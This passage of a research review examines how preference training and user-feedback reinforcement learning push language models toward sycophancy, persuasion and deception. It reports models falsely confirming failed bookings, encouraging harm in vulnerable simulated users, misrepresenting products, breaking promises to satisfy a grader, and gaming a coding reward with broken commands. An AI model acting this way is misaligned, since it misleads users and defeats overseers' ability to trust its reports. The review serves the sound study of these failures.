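The programming result holds up best, but that experiment used no preference data. Instead, the researchers wrote a rule to imitate how people check programs. The experiment's code also cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

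The repaired run also changed several other things. To separate their effects, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but withheld the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the stories mattered. But the reward hacking disappeared even without the stories, so their absence cannot have been its only cause, although the critique says that it was "entirely due" to them. The newer model or the new instructions must have helped. The researchers didn't have the compute to find out which, since each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They argue that the original finding is fragile in either case, which seems right.

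The replication's definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original one. It counts a run as hacked if reward rises while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues tested for U-Sophistry by checking whether approval rose out of proportion to accuracy, which can happen even when accuracy is flat. A model that got steadily better at arguing but no better at answering would therefore show U-Sophistry under their test without counting as hacked in the replication.

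The most important gap is that no humans judged the repaired model's answers. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, so we don't know how convincing those errors were. Nearly all of them could be well argued, as in the earlier planets example, where training also made the correct answer dominant. The repaired run is good evidence against the stronger form of the claim in this setting, because correct answers prevailed once the model could find them and the reward model could recognise them. It doesn't test the weaker form, that training makes a model's remaining errors more persuasive.

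The repaired reward model also had instructions to decide whether the answer was correct and not to trust any quotation that didn't exactly match the story. Ordinary preference training rarely provides this kind of help.

Wen and colleagues don't appear to have published a further reply, and nobody appears to have repeated the human study with the repaired setup. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports related evidence from a different experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, and the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). But a rise in misleading language doesn't show that people accept a larger share of wrong answers.

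### Persuasion where correctness was out of reach

The two studies support a narrower conclusion than the original paper's title, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the original reading task, the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so writing more persuasive arguments was almost the only way to earn more reward, and the policy learned to do that. When both models had the story, answering correctly became the easier way to earn reward.

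How far this applies to commercial training depends on how often developers reward answers that neither the model nor the rater can check. This is probably rare for school mathematics and common for questions about obscure facts, specialist advice or the contents of long documents. Neither study measured how often it happens. A larger model with search tools would find the right answer more often than Llama 2 did from a tenth of a story, but people also give such models harder questions.

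The experiment also involved no disagreements. The reading judges had never seen the passages before and had no opinion to defend. They saw one argument, couldn't reply to it, and gave a verdict. The programming judges assessed a finished program without proposing a solution of their own. If the results hold, they show people being wrongly persuaded before they had formed a view. That is probably easier than persuading someone who has already given the right answer, though Rahman and colleagues' wrong advisers did so about half the time.

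### Learning to give in from neutral data

Preference training can also change how a model handles disagreement when the training data contains hardly any disagreements. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. After the model answered, they sent one of 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it admit its mistake, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter version switched 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. A final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks left the rate roughly unchanged.

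OLMo's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on the earlier reweighting formula, which gives the best policy for any reward. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) × ln(new probability of y / old probability of y) + a constant for each prompt

Any change in a policy implies a reward that would have produced it. DPO adjusts the policy until the implied reward is higher for chosen answers than for rejected ones, with the same Bradley-Terry formula developers use to fit a reward model.

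No human rater chose between the answers in OLMo's data. In nearly half of the roughly 260,000 pairs, the developers simply labelled an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as chosen and one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. In most of the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those of 23 models.

With one model writing every chosen answer and another every rejected answer, the best-fitting reward has a simple form. Suppose a pair contains answers y₁ and y₂, and write C(y) and R(y) for the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models give an answer y. The odds that y₁ is the chosen one are

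C(y₁)R(y₂) / [C(y₂)R(y₁)]

The Bradley-Terry model predicts this if each answer's score is ln(C(y) / R(y)). Training therefore favours whatever the chosen model does more often than the rejected one, whether or not anyone wanted that behaviour. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, a log-ratio of about 3.1.

Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers, the models that write the training answers. The log-ratio of the two teachers' capitulation rates explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained models capitulated. With the original Qwen pair, the trained model capitulated 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were chosen, the rate was 0.6%, down from 12% before preference training. Six other methods that learn from chosen and rejected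 answers raised capitulation at least as much as DPO. Training the model only to imitate the chosen answers produced less than half the increase.

The preference pairs looked harmless. Only 4% came from conversations with several turns, and a scan found just 11 pairs in which the user corrected a fact, none of which showed the model abandoning a right answer. The labels even discouraged agreement with false beliefs. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise in the user's message, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for true premises.

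This complicates the account by Shapira and colleagues, in which sycophancy grows because preference labels favour agreeing with users' false beliefs. Here the labels favoured correcting those beliefs, and capitulation still rose. An auditor looking for sycophantic labels would have approved this dataset. Blank and colleagues also ranked the pairs by how closely each one's effect on the model's internal activations matched the change they wanted to prevent, but removing the top 60,000 didn't reduce capitulation. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so the tendency seems to be spread thinly over much of the data.

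The effect depends heavily on which models write the answers. In Tülu 3, another open model, preference training on pairs judged by GPT slightly reduced capitulation. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in those pairs with ones from the two Qwen models, capitulation more than doubled. They suggest drawing answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy, or from a large pool of models.

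This experiment concerns models giving in during arguments, which they could learn to do even if no rater enjoyed being agreed with. The larger model's answers were presumably better in most ways, but a tendency to give in came with them. Blank and colleagues trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured capitulation only on multiple-choice questions. They told the models to reply without any explanation, so a model couldn't defend its answer even if it kept it. They also counted only changes from right to wrong. A model that had become readier to revise any answer would correct more of its mistakes too, and we can't tell from the capitulation rate alone whether that happened.

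## Experiments that reward user approval or persuasion

The model in Blank and colleagues' experiment learned to give in from data that nobody had designed to reward giving in. Other researchers have deliberately chosen a reward for approval or persuasion, used it to train a model or select its answers, and measured the results. These experiments can show what such a reward produces, but not how much ordinary preference training rewards approval or persuasion.

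### A thumbs-up from simulated users

User ratings cost developers almost nothing to collect, so it is tempting to train on them directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models playing the users. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users who rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings before the next round. They used a version of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, not a comparison between two answers.

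In one setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Unlike the agent in Lang and colleagues' theory, this model could talk to the rater as well as hide its errors.

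In the other three settings, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in therapy-like conversations, to leave out the risks when advising users on whether to try something harmful such as smoking, and to agree with even extreme opinions on political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

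The researchers set up the simulated users to reward these behaviors, so it isn't surprising that the model eventually learned them. How quickly it learned them is more informative, because the training method can only reinforce replies that the model happens to produce, and the starting model almost never behaved this way except in some of the advice conversations.

In its written reasoning, the model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", but they caution that it may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply. The written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

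### Singling out the users who can be misled

Most real users wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Only the vulnerable users, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

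The reweighting formula explains why a few vulnerable users are enough for training to reinforce harmful encouragement. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement earns 1 from them and −1 from everyone else. A model that can't tell users apart would average −0.96 by encouraging everyone, so training would discourage it. But the formula applies to each prompt separately. If the prompt reveals which kind of user is present, encouragement earns 1 with vulnerable users, however rare they are.

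The same could happen in factual disputes, though Williams and colleagues didn't test this. In the earlier example with invented rewards, defending an error earned more than admitting it only if the defence succeeded more than about 71% of the time. Suppose one user in ten gives way 90% of the time and the others 40% of the time. The overall success rate is 45%, so a model that treated everyone alike would earn more by admitting its errors. A model that could recognise the users who usually give way would earn more by defending its errors to those users and admitting its errors to everyone else.

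This risk depends on how much information the model has about its rater. It usually has none about an annotator who will read the transcript later, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Williams and colleagues point out that crowdworkers who write their own messages, as Anthropic's did, are more vulnerable because their messages contain information about them.

Average scores can easily miss such selective behaviour. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored about the same as before on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

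Williams and colleagues also tried two safeguards. The first mixed public safety-training data into every round. Even when this made up 75% of the data, the model in the therapy setting remained about as harmful, though it looked safer on the public tests. The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully. This helped in several settings, but no version of the filter was best in all of them. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. A filter that looks for false statements would probably have similar trouble with a misleading argument made entirely of true ones.

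The main weakness of these experiments is that no real person rated anything. A language model instructed to reward flattery may do so far more consistently than a flattered human would. Williams and colleagues argue that only a small minority of real users would have to behave like the simulated ones for the results to carry over. That is reasonable for hidden booking errors, since nobody can see them. It is less certain for therapy, where the researchers' descriptions may separate vulnerable users from others more clearly than real conversations do. Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues' study of human judges as support, but the reading part of that study has since failed to replicate.

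### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for being chosen over a competitor. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated readers picked the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played the readers, using character descriptions from an existing dataset. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most readers chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

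The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source material, but the readers saw only the two messages, so they couldn't penalise invented details. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material.

The table shows the sales results. A gain of 6 points means the trained model won 56% of its contests against the untrained one. GPT-4o flagged pitches that misrepresented the product, and the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs of this check.

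| Model and training signal | Gain in win rate | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, choices | +0.08 points | 0.91% ± 0.20 | 1.43% ± 0.20 |
| Qwen3, choices and comments | +0.52 points | 0.91% ± 0.20 | 1.27% ± 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1, choices | +6.26 points | 2.28% ± 0.45 | 2.41% ± 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1, choices and comments | +5.93 points | 2.28% ± 0.45 | 2.60% ± 0.11 |

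The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from training Llama on choices alone, and the deception figure from training it on choices and comments. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. In two of the three runs of the check, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. Qwen's misrepresentation rose more clearly, but its sales hardly improved, although the two should have risen together if misrepresentation were driving sales.

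The ± figures also leave out variation between training runs. El and Zou checked the same pitches three times but didn't repeat the training, so another run might have produced a different result.

A repeat of the whole experiment described readers only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This time, Llama trained on choices and comments gained 7.09 points and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, with no overlap between the individual checks, which is better evidence of a trade-off. Populist language in campaign statements also rose with both audiences, both models and both training methods, though such language isn't necessarily false.

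In the social media experiments, competing for approval sometimes increased fabrication, but not always. With the first audience and both training signals, the share of Qwen's posts containing a figure that wasn't in the news story rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. For Llama, that share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts became more popular.

El and Zou also showed human participants pairs of pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the win rate in the simulation. This suggests that the simulated customers' preferences in sales pitches were similar to people's, but it doesn't show that people reward misrepresentation. At the measured rate, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have misrepresented the product, so most of their appeal must have come from something else.

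### Rewarding changes of mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The positions covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference between the groups' final ratings.

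To reward persuasion instead of approval, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations as a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change the participant's mind. They then used it for best-of-N selection, choosing the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates for each reply.

In open Llama models, selecting replies this way increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. For the smaller of the two models, the effect rose from about 6 to 9 points. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to help much. GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

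Prompting had a separate effect. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation, and the reward model chose only among replies written under the same prompt. The most effective prompt, which told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt that just asked the model to be persuasive. It also reduced accuracy in some of the most persuasive models. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this prompt, compared with 78% with the others.

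Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and models that made more claims got more of them wrong. But after accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones increased persuasion. When they told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. A reward for persuasion may therefore damage accuracy by encouraging a model to present more evidence, including made-up evidence. The invented statistics about open-access journals in Wen and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern.

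Tailoring arguments to a participant's views and background added only 0.43 points on average. This is some evidence that models can't easily exploit individual weaknesses, but it doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues' result. Their model learned which users would reward bad advice, which is a different skill from finding the best political argument for each person.

Two versions of GPT-4o also offer a hint about ordinary commercial training. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The March version predates the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in scale, so they attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed what changed, so outsiders can't tell whether preference data contributed.

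### What an assigned side leaves out

In these conversations, the researchers chose which position the model would argue for, and the model couldn't win by changing its answer, as it usually can in ordinary training. If a user disputes a model's claim that Venus is on average the nearest planet to Earth, agreeing on Mercury may earn more approval than even a very good defence of Venus. An experiment that prevents the model from changing its answer can show how a reward improves its arguments, but not whether training would lead it to argue rather than agree.

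The political positions also had no correct answer, so a participant who moved ten points towards a tax policy wasn't necessarily misled, even if some of the model's claims were false. Belief change also differs from approval, since people may shift their opinion slightly and still dislike having been lectured. An ordinary preference label would then penalise the conversation that this reward model scored highly.

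Training on persuasive examples might make a model more persuasive even without a reward model. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans rated their positions on ten political issues before and after reading texts about them. The researchers had trained a Llama model in three stages. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests to be persuasive, and then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used a relative of direct preference optimisation on pairs of arguments, labelling the one that had changed more minds as the winner.

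The average change in attitude was 0.103 on the study's scale after the first stage, 0.178 after the second and 0.185 after the third. Neutral texts produced a change of 0.056, and GPT-4 did no better. So imitation clearly increased the attitude change, but the preference stage added almost nothing.

Hackenburg and colleagues found roughly the opposite. Their reward model increased persuasion, while fine-tuning the same open models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations made the models' claims more accurate but did not noticeably increase persuasion. Differences in design could explain this. Dalmiere and colleagues took their preference pairs from the same arguments the model had already learned to imitate, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model drew on tens of thousands of conversations and chose a new reply at every turn.

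The null result is also imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for the preference stage's contribution runs from −0.05 to 0.06, which is wide compared with the total gain of 0.076 from imitation. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the second and third stages to be equivalent. They didn't preregister the study, and they didn't measure the accuracy of the texts or whether readers approved of them.

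### Following the grader

Besides picking up particular persuasive habits, a model might learn a more general strategy of working out what its rater rewards and doing that. Such a model could defend or admit an error depending on whether it expected the rater to reward confidence or honesty.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, would side with its grader over its users. A capable model might recognise a test if it were simply told what its grader rewarded, so the researchers fine-tuned two copies of o3 on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of Python code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither style was better, so if each copy wrote in the style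 its own grader supposedly rewarded, it was siding with the grader over the user.

The experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that didn't include safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the grader wasn't one of the two parties, the model's preferences changed much less during training. The shift toward the grader was clearest on short programming tasks and weaker or uncertain on some others.

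The next experiment tested whether the model would stay honest when honesty kept it from finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't complete its programming task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
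|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it dishonest. Its good behaviour depended on what it expected to earn reward, since it became honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite.

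This result is important for the general worry about training rewards, but it is only indirect evidence about winning arguments. The grader in the documents was an automated program that scores code, not a person the model could persuade. All the versions of the model came from a single training run, and none was the finished product.

It also contrasts with Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's finding that models deferred to users about as much when told that only a private grader would see the answer. The results may differ because the models and tasks did, or because the models did not believe the instruction, a problem Højmark and colleagues designed their method to avoid. They suggest using the method to study other tendencies. For this question, researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which raters reward a successful defence and another on documents in which raters reward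 admitting mistakes, but nobody appears to have tried this.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Many of the failures in these experiments depend on people responding before they learn the outcome. The user rates the booking assistant before discovering at the airport that they have no ticket, and the customer chooses a watch case before finding out what it's made of. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the remedy of letting raters see how the advice turned out before they judge it.

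Their main experiment used a shopping assistant. A customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, decided what to buy, and then chose the better of two interactions. It chose immediately in the ordinary version, but in the hindsight version it first learned more about the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. The researchers trained small Llama models on each kind of feedback.

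With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training, but the assistant's usefulness fell. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and usefulness both rose, and in the same example the assistant said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of the two assistants. The participants rated it after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

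| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Usefulness is −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. If the product meets the requirement, usefulness is the lowest price of any option that meets it divided by the price the customer paid.

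Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two assistants about equally, although one gave much worse advice, so a developer comparing immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. This is direct evidence that real people can approve of bad advice until they see its consequences. But both assistants had learned from simulated feedback, and the human study didn't include an untrained assistant, so we can't tell from it how much damage the immediate feedback did.

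Hindsight could also remove the incentive to win a dispute dishonestly. In the earlier example, successfully defending an error earned 0.9 and admitting it earned 0.7. If the rater learned the truth before giving the score, the same defence might earn only 0.3, less than admitting the error, however persuasive the model was. This is a prediction, because Liang and colleagues didn't test disputes.

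Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the researchers simulate them. The simulation must not depend on the assistant's claims, because otherwise a false claim about a television could make the simulated television better. If the simulation is independent of those claims, the assistant can't improve its score by making the customer too optimistic, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

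The simulator has to be right about the disputed fact, though. In the shopping experiment, the researchers had a table of every product's features. But a simulator that shared the common belief that Venus is, on average, the nearest planet to Earth would confirm the wrong answer instead of exposing it, and most users would never experience consequences that revealed a mistake like that.

Participants who didn't buy anything received no further information, so an assistant could also avoid bad ratings by talking people out of a purchase, much as the booking assistant learned to do. The hindsight assistant didn't rely mainly on this tactic, since its usefulness averaged 0.43 and not buying scores zero.

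The benefit extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher is better, the untrained Llama 3 model averaged 0.44, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.43, and the one trained on hindsight feedback 0.50. Their sycophancy scores, where lower is better, were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 respectively. The differences in sycophancy are small, and these tests didn't measure whether the model would admit a mistake after a user correctly objected.

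## Conversation records, user ratings and engagement metrics in deployed products

A company with a popular chatbot can use real users' ratings, complaints and decisions to return or stay away, instead of simulating users. When the model and a user disagree, what the model learns depends on which reply the developers score and whether they score it before or after the user reacts.

### Which reply gets the label

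A long conversation usually becomes several training examples, one for each of the model's replies. Each example contains the conversation up to that reply, the reply itself and a label for it. The earlier messages affect what counts as a good reply, but the label applies only to the reply.

Users in these datasets had different reasons for taking part. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own messages and chose between two replies at each step. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, describe two public collections of conversations, one from Chatbot Arena and the other called WildChat. Chatbot Arena's visitors mostly want to test the models, so the conversations are short and contain many odd requests. WildChat came from a service that offered free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for conversation logs. Its users brought everyday tasks and left no ratings,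 so researchers have to infer what they thought of a reply from what they wrote next.

When a rater compares two replies, both follow the same conversation history, so anything the history adds equally to both scores cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. In a dispute, the comparison can reward the better response to an objection, but it can't penalise the mistake that provoked the objection or credit the model if the user is persuaded two messages later.

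Comparing two replies to the same conversation cancels out the effect of their shared history, but a rating of a single reply doesn't. Han and colleagues attached each heart reaction to the reply that received it and gave the reward model up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They acknowledge that a reaction late in a conversation may concern something earlier. For example, a user who has just accepted a wrong answer might put a heart on the model's friendly goodbye, and training would then reinforce the goodbye instead of the argument that persuaded the user.

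One experiment tested how much information is lost when replies are rated singly instead of compared. It kept one reply from each of Anthropic's preference pairs, labelled good or bad, and trained a reward model on those labels. The model was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the intact pairs. But the labels came from crowdworkers comparing final replies, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a rating is attached to the wrong reply.

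### One dispute, four signals

In the planets example, suppose the model correctly answers Mercury and the user insists on Venus. The model could concede and apologise, politely keep its answer and explain it once, or continue arguing for several messages until the user agrees.

The table gives plausible scores for each response under four signals. They are judgements, not measurements.

| Signal | Concede | Hold politely | Argue until the user agrees |
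|---|---|---|---|
| Informed annotator compares last replies | Low | High | High if accurate, lower if overbearing |
| Thumbs-up from the user | Likely | Less likely | Possible at the end |
| Tone of the user's next message | Warm | Often another objection | Objections, then agreement |
| Return visit | Hardly affected | Hardly affected | Hardly affected, unless the argument was tiresome |

The annotator can look up the distances, and judges each message without waiting for the user's reaction. A user who believes the answer is Venus doesn't have that advantage, and would see a concession as confirmation that they were right and a polite refusal to concede as the chatbot repeating its mistake. Return visits depend on so many other things that one argument about planets would barely affect them.

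If the model had started with Venus and the user had correctly objected that it is Mercury, the annotator's ranking would reverse, because conceding would be correct and both kinds of defence would be wrong. The other three rankings would hardly change. A user would still like hearing that they were right, and a user whom the model had talked into Venus might still leave a thumbs-up.

Arguing to the end would probably succeed less often when the user is right, because people who were right were harder to persuade in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. A user who later discovers the truth may also trust the chatbot less, though few people check facts like the average distance to Venus.

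### Learning from what users write next

*WildReward* rates chatbot replies by the tone of the user's next message. A language model sorted WildChat users' follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction, and the researchers dropped the neutral ones, leaving about 186,000 replies with scores from 1 to 4. A reply scores 1 if the user rejects it, 2 if the user points out an error, 3 if the user engages with it and 4 if the user is clearly satisfied.

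In the planets dispute, a concession followed by warm thanks would score 4, and a polite defence followed by "No, it's Venus" would score 2. If the model needed three messages to convince the user, those messages might score 2, 2 and 4, an average of about 2.7. So conceding scores higher on this signal than a long argument, even one the model wins. A defence that convinced the user immediately could score as well as a concession.

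The researchers found that even a few unfair complaints can badly distort a reward model. They used a language model to look for users who had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the final dataset. With the corrections, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time; without them, it did so only 28.5% of the time. When the request was harmless and the right choice was to help, the model chose correctly more often without the corrections (97.0%) than with them (72.0%), so it had apparently learned to favour compliance in general.

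Mistaken complaints about facts could have a similar effect. The main text of *WildReward* describes no comparable check for them. Such a check would be harder to build because it would need the correct answer, whereas a refusal can usually be judged from the request alone.

Even so, users' complaints contain information about correctness. On a difficult test of whether superficial style distracts a reward model from the better answer, the larger *WildReward* model chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. The researchers attribute this to people complaining about long-winded wrong answers when they are trying to get something done. The models also differ in other ways, so the training data may not account for the whole gap. The explanation also applies only to errors that users notice, since they don't complain about wrong answers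 that convince them.

Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results. They labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback. Praise was rare, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to sort the messages into praise, complaints and neither, its labels matched theirs only 55% of the time.

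Training on this feedback gave mixed results. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and fine-tuned small models on them. With WildChat data, one model scored higher on short, simple questions when trained on answers written with the complaint in view (6.86, compared with 6.38 without it), but lower on harder questions (23.4, compared with 28.0). One possible explanation they offer is that learning to guess what users wanted made the model worse at following clear instructions. Their categories don't separate fair complaints from mistaken ones, so they can't be used to determine how much of the noise came from users being wrong.

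Some newer methods revise the model's original answer instead of just scoring it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its reply using the user's follow-up, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. If the user wrongly said the answer was Venus and the rewrite agreed, the pair would teach the model to answer Venus before anyone had objected. The researchers discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, but this would remove the Venus pair only if the reward model scored the wrong answer below the correct one.

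They also tested the method on mathematics, where average accuracy over four tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But they simulated the users, and all 10,000 solutions these users criticized did contain errors. The result therefore shows that a model can learn from users who are right, but not what the same training does when some of them are wrong.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites or a reward model. Their method runs the model on the same conversation twice, the second time with the user's next message added as a hint, and compares the probabilities of each token in the original reply:

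training signal = ln(probability with the hint / probability without it)

Training makes a token more likely if its signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model gave "Mercury" a probability of 80%, and the hint that it must be Venus lowers this to 40%. The signal is ln(0.4 / 0.8), or about −0.69, so training pushes the model away from the right answer. If the hint doesn't change the probability, the signal is zero. The method therefore carries a model's existing tendency to defer into the answers it gives before anyone has disagreed.

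It could also reinforce successful persuasion. If a user accepts the wrong answer and writes "Thanks, I never knew that about Venus", the hint would probably make "Venus" more likely.

Neither problem was large enough to show up in the overall results. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved slightly on all five main tests, and its score on a general knowledge test rose from 62.5 to 63.3. The conversations came from a feedback-rich selection, and none of the tests involved a user who disputes a right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones.

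*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) extends the idea to personal agents that learn during use from their owners' repeated requests, corrections and explicit feedback. An agent that learns from only one person has nobody else's feedback to offset that person's mistakes.

Commercial products already use this kind of training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version of its coding model every five hours. In a test on users, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Keeping the code is a better sign of correctness than a thumbs-up, because people tend to remove code that doesn't work.

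The model still found ways around the reward. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test, and that each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. That is fair for failures that users or developers notice, but feedback on an edit typically arrives within an hour, and a bug that came with a good explanation can take much longer to surface.

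### Hearts, retries and return visits

Meta has published a rare test of an approval signal on live users. Han and colleagues compared an ordinary version of their model with versions trained partly to earn heart reactions. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more than the ordinary version, or about 1.28 per thousand replies instead of 1.

The heart-trained model's average score from a separate helpfulness reward model fell from 1.53 to 1.28. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference of 0.25 corresponds to annotators preferring the heart-trained model's answer about 44% of the time. The 16% drop the researchers report means little because such scores have no meaningful zero.

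The replies became more cheerful, and the model started saying goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% because users often leave a heart as a conversation ends. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The researchers also found that the heart reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone. Such a reward does little to favor wrong answers over right ones, but it doesn't discourage wrong answers either.

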